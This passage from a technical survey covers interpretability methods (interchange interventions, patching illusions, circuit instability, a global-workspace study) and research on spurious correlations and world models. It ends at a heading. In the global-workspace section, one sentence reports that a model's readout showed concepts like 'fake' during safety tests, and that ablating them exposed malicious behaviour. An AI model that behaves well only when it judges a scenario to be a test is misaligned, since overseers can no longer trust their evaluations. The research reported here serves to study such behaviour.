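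An interchange intervention also copies an activation, but it tests a hypothesis about what the activation represents. The researcher writes down an algorithm, matches one of its variables to part of the network, and makes the same swap in the algorithm and the network. Suppose she doesn't know what *u* holds. She keeps (1, 2, 4) as the base input and copies *u* from two source inputs.

| Hypothesis about *u* | Predicted answer, source (4, 5, 7) | Predicted answer, source (5, 5, 9) |
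|---|---|---|
| It holds *a* | 10 | 11 |
| It holds *a* + *b* | 13 | 14 |
| It holds *b* + *c* | 13 | 15 |

The network answers 13 and 14. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of *N* swaps for which the two answers agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\text{network's answer after swap } i = \text{algorithm's answer after swap } i\}$$

The three hypotheses score 0%, 100% and 50%. All three give the correct sum on ordinary inputs, so only interventions can distinguish them. Even the swap with (4, 5, 7) doesn't distinguish two of them.

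### When a used pattern looks unused

Suppose two components of a network, *A* and *B*, both copy an input *X* that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either component is 1. Ablating only one of them doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who tests components one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither.

In this network the backup is always active. In language models, other components can also compensate after an ablation, which McGrath and colleagues (2023) called the hydra effect (cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*). Ablating *A* and *B* together would reveal their role, but a network with 100 heads has 4,950 pairs to test, and there may be more than one backup.

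Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for such redundancy in the simplest SAE features, those tied to one word. They selected features whose decoder direction closely matched the model's embedding of a single token. Wherever such a feature was active in 4,096 passages, they subtracted it and recorded the change in the token's logit, its score before softmax. As a control, they ablated features from the same SAE with a similar average activation. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, ablating the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the control features, after correction for multiple tests.

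Significant effects can still be small. For Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, a published set of SAEs, the token's logit dropped by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. If the other logits stay the same, these drops reduce the token's odds by about 2% and 23%. Some of the effect is expected anyway, because a direction that resembles a token's embedding often raises that token's logit directly. Cho and colleagues controlled for this by comparing with other features of similar alignment, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine settings.

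It is less clear whether the result shows that the model uses the feature. When a feature is active on the word "dog", the model is predicting the next word at that position. A lower logit for "dog" therefore means the model has become less likely to write "dog" twice in a row, which probably isn't what the feature is for.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether the token remained readable after the ablation. They applied the model's output step directly to the same layer and noted the token's rank among all tokens. With LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, the token stayed within twice its earlier rank for 96–98% of features, compared with 62–71% for GemmaScope on Gemma 2. They describe this as recovery, but they read the token before any later component could respond, so the layer must already have held the token's identity in other directions.

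They conclude that a feature's causal role depends on the SAE that produced it. The LlamaScope results support this only weakly, because the language model changed along with the SAE. A comparison on a single model, Gemma 3 1B, is better evidence. Ablations had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope and in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK. So when ablating an SAE feature has no effect, the SAE may have captured only part of a pattern the network uses.

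### When an unused pattern looks used

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how patching a direction can change the output exactly as a hypothesis predicts, even though the network doesn't normally use that direction.

Three activations are enough to produce this illusion. Let *x* be −1 or 1, let the network store it as (*x*, *x*, 0), and let the output be the first activation plus twice the third. The second activation always equals *x*, but the output does not depend on it. The third could affect the output, but it is always zero, so it forms a dormant pathway.

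A researcher now patches along the direction (0, 1, 1), from an input with *x* = 1 into one with *x* = −1. The two inputs differ by 2 in the second activation and by 0 in the third. Patching along this direction splits the difference equally, adding 1 to both activations, which turns (−1, −1, 0) into (−1, 0, 1). The output changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, just as if *x* had changed. The direction seems to hold the network's representation of *x*, but the network actually uses the first activation, which is still −1.

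Patching the two parts separately exposes the problem, since they have an effect only in combination. Patching the second activation alone does nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching the third alone does nothing because it is zero for both inputs.

Makelov and colleagues concluded that researchers can still patch directions but need further evidence that a direction is faithful to the network's normal computation. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion also covers some reasonable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions.

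The objection has some merit. In the same small network, the direction (1, 1, 0) is the natural choice because it is the difference between the activations for the two values of *x*. It also contains a part that does not affect the output, but here the other part, the first activation, produces the whole effect by itself. A part that does not affect the output is therefore harmless as long as the remaining part produces the effect alone, with values that occur naturally.

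### When the mapping does the computation

Interchange interventions are part of a wider theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some mapping between them makes interventions on the algorithm's variables and on the network have matching effects. The mapping is necessary because a network rarely stores a variable in one neuron. The mapping translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of these, and the inverse mapping turns the result back into activations. Most studies allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, although the theory doesn't require this.

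In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a limit, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These include that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output from some activation.

The tiny adding task shows roughly why. Suppose a network with random weights turns (1, 2, 4) into a meaningless list of activations that no other input produces. Because the list is unique, an unrestricted mapping can translate it into the coordinates *a* + *b* = 3 and *c* = 4. When the researcher replaces the 3 with 10, the inverse mapping returns activations for which the random network happens to output 14. The IIA is 100% even though the mapping, not the network, did the addition.

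Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in practice. When the task was to identify which of two people in a short story receives something, flexible mappings reached 100% IIA on language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. On a task that involves comparing pairs of items, the mappings exceeded 80% IIA on small random networks.

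Linear mappings avoid this problem, but a low score could then just mean that the network doesn't store the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a mapping should be. However, they found that simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, which suggests a partial solution. A researcher could report IIA at several levels of complexity and run the randomised-network test at each one. If a trained network needs a much simpler mapping than random networks do, it has learned something relevant to the algorithm, though this doesn't prove that it runs the algorithm.

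### Identifiability

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats these failures as cases of a statistical problem. An interpretability study has to choose the questions it asks about the network, the explanations it allows and the way it measures error. Each explanation *e* then has an average error over the questions *q*:

$$L(e) = \text{average over } q \text{ of } D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)$$

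The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest average error, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as a rotation of the axes. IIA is the special case of 1 − *L* in which every question is a swap and each answer is scored as right or wrong.

The paper distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may be equally well supported. The first is underspecification, where many explanations fit the recorded data. It mainly affects methods that observe without intervening, such as probes. In the bird classifier, for example, the data fit both "this direction stands for waterbirds" and "this direction stands for water". The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. This mainly affects causal methods, because an experiment can confirm any one of the mechanisms.

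The paper's worked example is the network with *A* and *B*. A common way to test a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. The table shows the output each candidate circuit predicts.

| Circuit | *X* = 0 | *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, with *A* set to 1 | *X* = 0, with *B* set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *B* alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
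| *A* and *B* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Full network** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns show the common test, which three circuits pass. Setting *A* or *B* to 1 while the input is 0 rules out two of them, leaving the circuit that contains both *A* and *B*. Further tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly.

The paper recommends richer interventions to address overdetermination and a narrower choice of explanations to address underspecification. Narrowing the choice produces a unique answer more often, but doesn't make that answer correct. If a researcher allows only explanations about animals, they will conclude that the direction in the bird classifier represents waterbirds, whether or not the network is responding to the water.

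Ties between explanations also occur in trained networks. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively through the possible explanations of very small networks. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found many incompatible explanations, whether they first located a circuit and then interpreted it or first proposed an algorithm and then looked for it in the network. They found the same in networks with random weights. Many circuits remained even when they kept only those that reproduced the behaviour and had no unnecessary parts. Such a search is possible only in tiny networks, so we can't use it to count the explanations of a language model.

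### How much discovered circuits vary

Larger networks have too many connections to test every possible circuit. Researchers usually estimate the effect of patching each connection, average it over many inputs, and keep the connections with the largest effects. Exact patching needs a separate run for every connection and input, so they often use a shortcut called attribution patching. It estimates the effect by multiplying the difference between the replacement and original activations by the slope of the output at the original activation.

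This shortcut can be badly wrong when the slope changes between the old and new activation values. If the loss is (*x* − 3)² and the activation *x* is 3, the slope is zero, so the shortcut predicts that setting *x* to zero will have no effect, but the loss rises by 9. The average slope between 3 and 0 is −3, and multiplying it by the change of −3 gives the correct 9. Averaging the slope this way is called integrated gradients.

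In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), McCann compared both methods with measured ablations. In Pythia-70M, the shortcut's correlation with the measured effects was 0.05, compared with 0.98 for integrated gradients. Each correlation rests on only six points, one per layer. But the shortcut also did poorly in a small transformer trained with five seeds, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59. With enough steps, integrated gradients must equal the effect of the ablation, so its high correlation shows only that the calculation was accurate.

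Méloux and colleagues measured how these problems affect circuits. Even with exact patching in GPT-2, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its average. With the gradient shortcut, it often exceeded the average. They then drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. The overlap between two circuits, meaning the number of connections they shared divided by the number found in at least one of them, averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. At that overlap, two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14.

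The researchers' choice of settings had an even larger effect. In one task, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. The most typical circuit for this task had 28 connections. Another combination of settings gave a circuit with 10, and the reported overlap of 0.086 implies that the two circuits shared only 3. Yet they matched the full model about equally well by this measure: each disagreed with it on about 20% of inputs.

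The results for the other two tasks are less informative because, in the same model, those circuits disagreed with the full model on roughly 70–80% of inputs. A difference between two circuits matters little if neither explains the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues also point out that instability does not prove non-identifiability, since some of it may come from limited data or rough approximations and would disappear with better methods. They suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

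### Realism and simplicity

Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, even if many explanations fit the evidence so far. The network with *A* and *B* gives this realist view some support. Its wiring connects both components to the output, and the ambiguity arose only because the common test included too few interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't dispute that there may be one true algorithm, but argues that a realist still needs evidence that singles it out. In a large network, a backup pathway may be active only in some contexts, so nobody knows beforehand which interventions would reveal it.

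Another response is to choose the simplest explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case where researchers need a rule for choosing. Two teams studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and published explanations that seemed valid but were inconsistent with each other. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities in the explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

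These measures can give conflicting results. The modular addition network might use a memorised table of all 12,769 answers or the trigonometric algorithm with its five frequencies. The table is a single entity, while the algorithm needs several. Written out in full, the table takes about 87,000 bits, far more than the algorithm, but a very short program can generate it by adding and taking remainders. The table therefore does better on two of the three measures, although the finished network uses the algorithm.

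Choosing the simplest circuit also fails in the network with *A* and *B*, because the smallest circuits that pass the common test are *A* alone and *B* alone, and both are wrong. Even if one were right, no rule that treats the two components alike could choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use other criteria besides simplicity to choose between explanations, and they count fruitfulness among the most important. Fruitfulness is how well an explanation predicts observations that weren't available when it was proposed.

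### The global workspace study

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.), which uses several kinds of intervention to support a claim about how a language model is organised as a whole. Gurnee and colleagues start from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes run in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace they can all read. They argue that language models have a small set of representations with a similar role, which a model can report, keep active when asked and use flexibly in reasoning. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

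To find these representations, they calculated how a small change to the activations at layer ℓ and position *t* shifts the final layer at the same or a later position *t*′. They averaged this over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying this matrix by the one that scores output tokens gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. A strong activation along the direction for "done" means the model is disposed to write "done" at some point, though not necessarily next. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, its activations were strong along the directions for "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. They call the set of activations that combine a few of these directions the J-space.

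One intervention swaps two concepts. If a model's activation is 5 along the direction for "Paris" and 1 along the one for "Rome", the swap makes them 1 and 5 and leaves everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. When another intervention suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. A third ablated individual concepts. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout, and ablating those concepts could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

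The suppression result is more informative than the swap result. The lens selects directions by their average effect on what a model writes, so we would expect changing them to change what the model reports. This selection less easily explains why the model still writes fluently after losing the same directions. However, any large disturbance might damage complex reasoning before fluency, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of removing an equally large part of the activations outside the J-space.

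The definition of the J-space also needs a limit on how many token directions may combine, because there are more tokens than dimensions and unlimited combinations could describe any activation. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is somewhat arbitrary, and they varied it. They also recalculated the lens with effects on the current position only, with attention patterns held fixed, and with different numbers of prompts, and report that the overall results stayed the same.

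They also tested their account by training a model. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say about a situation should change how it acts there. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readout. Ablating these representations largely reversed the improvement. This is good evidence that the training changed behaviour through these representations, but weaker evidence for a workspace, because training that made ethical concepts more active everywhere might have produced the same results.

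Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens is only an approximation and that its basic form covers only single-token concepts. They also note that the brain's workspace is thought to need loops that send information back to earlier stages, and a transformer has no such loops between its layers. They say it is unclear whether concepts compete for entry in the same way.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from invited experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory of a global workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache say they exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny may have improved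 the study, but it isn't an independent replication. The website Neuronpedia offers readouts for open models, which should make it easier for other researchers to repeat the interventions.

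## Tests on shifted data

Interventions can show that a network uses a pattern, but the pattern may still reflect a coincidence. If researchers ablated the water detector in the bird classifier, the classifier's answers would change because it relies on water. To find out whether water is a reliable sign of a waterbird, researchers have to change the photographs instead of the network.

### Invariance and how to look for it

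A pattern is invariant if its relation to the label stays the same across datasets collected under different conditions, for example in two countries. Write Φ for the pattern and *Y* for the label. For any two datasets *e* and *e*′ and every value *v* of the pattern, invariance requires

$$P_e(Y \mid \Phi = v) = P_{e'}(Y \mid \Phi = v)$$

The idea comes from statistics. In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed invariant prediction, which tests every set of candidate variables for a stable relation to the outcome and keeps only the variables that appear in all the sets that pass. They reasoned that a prediction from an outcome's direct causes should survive a change of conditions, unless the change acts on the outcome itself. A network that reads pixels has no ready-made list of variables to test. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM),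 which adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here Φ is the score the network gives to an image, $R_e$ is the average loss on dataset *e*, and *w* rescales all the scores. If the scores are too confident on one dataset, shrinking them would reduce the loss there, so the slope of the loss with respect to *w* is not zero and the network receives a penalty, weighted by λ.

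Suppose that half the birds in two equally large datasets are waterbirds, and that shape and background point to the right label in these shares of the photographs:

| Pattern | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Background | 95% | 90% | 50% |

Ordinary training favours the background, which is right 92.5% of the time on average. The network would gain nothing by also using shape. If shape and background err independently, the best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is 2.5 for the background and 1.7 for shape. The network therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree, and its accuracy falls to 50% in use.

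Requiring invariance rules out the background, because 95% and 90% differ, and leaves shape. IRM reaches the same choice through its penalty. A score based on the background has a single confidence level, and 92.5% is too low for the first dataset and too high for the second. This gives a penalty of 0.0079, the sum of the squared slopes. A shape score with a confidence of 85% suits both datasets and has no penalty. But its total loss is higher, 0.85 compared with 0.53, so λ has to be about 40 before the shape score beats the background score.

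Besides the need to choose λ, IRM has deeper weaknesses. Kamath and colleagues showed in 2021 that a zero penalty doesn't guarantee invariance. If shape were right 95% of the time in the example, a score with a weight of 2.94 on shape and 2.04 on the background would have no penalty on either dataset and a lower loss than shape alone. Its confidence would still depend on the background. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved that IRM can need more datasets than there are dimensions of coincidental features, even in a simple linear setting. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned ordinary training with equal care, they found that IRM and similar methods had no clear advantage over it on image benchmarks.

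A test for invariance can also reject a good pattern. If fog hid the outlines of some birds in the second dataset, classifying by shape might be correct 85% of the time in the first dataset and 70% in the second. Shape would then fail the test, even though it is what distinguishes the birds.

### A coincidence in every dataset

Suppose the background matches the label 95% of the time in both datasets. Background and shape then both pass the test. IRM would choose the background because it gives a lower loss. Invariant prediction would select neither, since shape alone and background alone both pass and have no variable in common. The background's correlation with the label is spurious but stable across the two datasets, and no statistic calculated from them can show that the background will match only 50% of the time in use.

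More photographs from the same places wouldn't help, but a few from the right place would. If the background still matched 95% of the time there, six or more mismatches among 20 photographs would occur only about three times in 10,000. If it matched 50% of the time, we would expect ten mismatches. Choosing the right place requires outside knowledge, such as that ducks also walk on grass.

*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines invariant features as those that determine the label, and spurious features as those that merely correlate with it. By this causal definition, an image's background is spurious even if it matches the label in every dataset collected so far. People usually want the causal definition but can test only the statistical one.

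Yang and colleagues studied coincidental patterns that are too rare to detect by comparing datasets. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or random pixel noise, to a few training images of one class, and trained networks with five seeds on sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then measured the share of test images for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, three altered training images were enough to raise this share significantly on all three datasets and for both classes they tried. In some cases, one altered image was enough.

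Accuracy hardly changed on ordinary test images but dropped when the researchers added the pattern to them, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed the shortcut. Weight decay and input noise both weakened the effect. The added patterns were artificial and identical every time, which probably made them easier to learn than a natural coincidence would be. Yang and colleagues cite a natural case, in which a single training photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background made a classifier more likely to label anyone against a pink background as Tony Blair.

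### Useful features with too little weight

A network that relies on a shortcut may also have learned the features it would need to work without it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained image classifiers on versions of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In the standard version, only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a land bird on water or a water bird on land. The table gives the network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

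| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network whose training backgrounds always matched did worse than guessing on the hardest combination, but recognised the same birds almost perfectly on grey. It had features for birds but gave them too little weight. The network in the last row had never seen a background, so it could not have learned the coincidence, yet it scored about the same with backgrounds as the network trained on the 95% version. A low score on unusual combinations can therefore come from unfamiliar scenery as well as from a shortcut.

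These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may have learned their bird features before the shortcut. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained other networks from scratch on pairs of images, one above the other. The upper image was a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart, and the lower one was harder to classify. When both images always matched the label during training, the networks used only the digit and scored 0% on the worst combination of upper and lower images. This is an extreme case of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on simple features and ignore complex ones that predict equally well.

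Even then, a probe trained on the network's last activations could often identify the lower image. It succeeded when that image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but when the image was a car or truck, the probe did well only if the upper digit had disagreed with the label in at least a few training examples. Simplicity bias can therefore prevent a network from learning a feature at all, but it usually affects how much the network relies on it.

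Last-layer retraining makes use of this. The last layer of a classifier is a weighted sum of the features below it. Kirichenko and colleagues froze everything else and fitted new weights on a small set of images in which every combination was equally common. On standard benchmarks, this matched or beat the best methods of the time. But assembling a balanced set requires knowing that the background is the problem, so the method doesn't solve the case in which the coincidence holds everywhere. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy for the worst group, but that the model remains susceptible to the spurious correlation.

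### Separate neurons for the shortcut

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied how networks learn a shortcut alongside a core feature. In one experiment on strings of bits, the core feature was the parity of ten bits, which set the label, and the shortcut was the parity of four others, which agreed with the label 90% of the time. A network with 100 hidden neurons learned the shortcut first. Different neurons then learned the core feature, while almost all the shortcut neurons kept to the shortcut's bits. In image classifiers, they retrained the last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut, and found that few neurons had large weights in both. Last-layer retraining worked mainly by reducing the weights of the shortcut neurons.

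Their analysis also explains why the shortcut delays the core feature. Suppose the shortcut is right with probability λ, and the network predicts from it with exactly that confidence. Its error is then 1 − λ on the examples where the shortcut is right and λ on the others, which averages 2λ(1 − λ). An untrained network has an error of ½ on every example. The signal for learning the core feature therefore shrinks by the factor

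$$\frac{2\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1/2} = 4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

This is 0.36 when the shortcut is right 90% of the time and 0.04 when it is right 99% of the time. With unlimited fresh examples, the network learned the core feature perfectly even at 99%, but with limited data the delay led to worse results.

The shortcut often remained after the network had learned the core feature. If $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_s$ are the strengths with which the network applies the core feature and the shortcut, its loss is

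$$-\lambda \log \sigma(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\log \sigma(\gamma_c - \gamma_s)$$

where σ turns a score into a probability. With no core feature, the best strength for the shortcut is log(λ/(1 − λ)), or 2.2 when λ is 0.9. Qiu, Kuang and Goel write that it would fall to zero if the core feature became infinitely strong. By their own formula, however, it approaches half its original value, which is 1.1. At that level, the shortcut can't overrule a strong core feature, but it could still decide the answer for an input where the core feature is hard to detect.

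In the experiments, a shortcut that was right about 60% of the time faded as the core feature developed, while more reliable shortcuts persisted. A pattern may therefore last through training because it reflects a coincidence that was reliable in the data. The clean division between neurons is less certain to hold on other data, because Qiu, Kuang and Goel built their datasets with the shortcut and core feature in separate parts of the input.

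They also found that the order of learning does not always reveal shortcuts. Several methods stop training early and treat the examples that the network gets wrong as exceptions to the coincidence. This works if the network learns the shortcut well before anything else. When the two features were closer in difficulty, the network learned them together, and the overlap between the examples it got wrong and the real exceptions stayed below 0.5.

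### Identity words in toxicity classifiers

Language models learn shortcuts from words that often occur with a label. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) studied two BERT models that classify online comments as toxic or harmless. Earlier work had found that one of them treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and its developers had trained the other to avoid this.

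Wong and colleagues replaced each model's last layer with a sparse one that used only a handful of features, then looked at which words activated those features. For the first model, identity words made up 27% of the words shown for features that indicated toxicity. For the corrected model, identity words no longer appeared for toxicity features but made up 43% of the words for features that indicated harmlessness. The correction had apparently reversed the shortcut instead of removing it. Adding "christianity" to the end of three toxic comments made the model with the sparse layer label them harmless.

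The scores in these examples crossed the 0.5 boundary, but only from about 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49. The sparse layer is also new, so it shows which features are sufficient for the task, but not exactly how the original layer weighted them. The original layer, however, was much harder to inspect. When the researchers kept only its five most heavily weighted features, accuracy on toxic comments fell from 83% to 55%, while the sparse layer kept its accuracy of 82%.

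### Good predictions without the underlying rule

More recent studies address the broader question of whether a model that predicts well has learned the rule that generates its data. Many researchers call such a rule, together with the quantities it works on, a world model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed the inductive-bias probe. This probe is a training experiment, unlike the probes described so far, which are classifiers on activations. It measures the assumptions a model tends to apply when it learns a new task from a few examples.

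One of their tasks is a walk along a line with five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right" both end at position 2, so they share the same state. Vafa and colleagues first train a model to predict the next move. They then give every position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences, and record its answers for new ones. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If the fine-tuned model is *m*, two scores summarise the results:

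$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \text{same state}\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \text{different states}\big)$$

A model that relies on position should treat sequences with the same end position alike and should often treat sequences with different end positions differently. Scores for these two behaviors are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the five-position line, a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68 and an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92, although both always predicted legal moves.

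In the board game Othello, the state is the whole board. The last column of this table comes from a separate test, in which the models learned to identify which colour had more pieces.

| Model | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on piece majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Mamba-2, trained on Othello | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97% |
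| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82% |

The transformer trained on Othello did no better than an untrained network on the two scores. But training raised accuracy on the majority task from 75% to 96%, and the answer to that task depends entirely on the board. The scores therefore don't capture everything the model gained from training.

Vafa and colleagues found a plausible reason for the low scores. The models were more likely to give two different boards the same answer if the boards allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reproduce the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. The model seems to keep only as much of the board as its training task requires. This resembles a shortcut, since the coarser description is perfectly reliable for predicting legal moves but fails on tasks that need the rest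 of the board.

Their best-known experiment concerns planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, one of them proportional to cos(cos(2.19 $m_1$)). As a control, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

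The researchers ran a smaller version of the test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but didn't identify the force values as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and none of the resulting formulas was Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence about language models in general, and newer models have since replaced all three.

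### Kepler, Newton and the effect of fine-tuning

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the planetary failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. The encoding divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. In the finished model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token embeddings with an *R*² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. A network can't calculate the force accurately without an accurate distance. In small experiments, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map of the coordinates.

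Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on plain coordinates, adding noise to the past positions so that the models would become robust to their own errors. The networks' internal representations depended on how many past positions they were given.

| Positions in view | Probe for force (*R*²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

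With a long view, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done. With two positions, it has too little information for this approach. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is roughly

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2 a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The network already has the two positions, so the acceleration is the only thing it still needs to calculate. In these simulations, the acceleration depends only on the planet's current position, so it would be useful to know how well the same probe does on a random network.

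The network with the longer context made better predictions, although it represented force less accurately. Liu and colleagues argue that only the Newtonian version captures the mechanism, and speculate, without testing it, that this version would cope better with situations outside its training data. Kepler's ellipses are also no coincidence, since they hold for every planet that moves under its sun's gravity alone. Both descriptions would therefore pass a test for invariance across such solar systems, and researchers would have to add something like a second heavy star to separate them. The reply also probes its networks on a simpler problem than the original, with one planet and a fixed solar mass, so it doesn't show how they would do on Vafa and colleagues' test.

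Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, raise the more general objection that fine-tuning can damage the structure a researcher wants to measure. In their tests on orbits and fluid flow, linear probes on frozen networks recovered physical quantities in unfamiliar conditions with correlations above 0.90. With methods that adapted the network, the correlation could fall to about 0.05.

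Damage from fine-tuning is a serious concern for the inductive-bias probe, but it probably doesn't explain the Othello results. Vafa and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning steps, and the transformer's scores were much the same after 10 steps (0.78 and 0.59) as after 500 (0.71 and 0.63). They also point out that a probe can't show which of several readable descriptions a model relies on. Both sides could be right about the planets, because a network may contain the right quantity and still give it little weight when it learns something new, as with the birds on water. Running the inductive-bias probe with everything but the last layer frozen would help to settle this, because the features would stay intact.

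Some models do use the state of the world they simulate. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two networks that simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes read the state of the game almost as well as more flexible probes, and interventions on these representations had the expected effects, with correlations above 0.95. But a network can track the ball correctly and still apply a familiar rule in a situation where a different one holds.

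*World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026) tests whether a model can apply a rule it has just seen when that rule differs from the one common in training. The model first watches a video in which colliding objects follow the unusual rule. It then sees half a second of a new scene, before any collision, and has to predict the next five seconds. That half-second fits both rules equally well, so the model can choose the right future only if it has learned from the video. The researchers calculate the future under each rule from the same starting point and check which one the prediction resembles more. They conclude that world models favor what they learned in training over what the video shows.

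## Experiments on keeping and removing patterns

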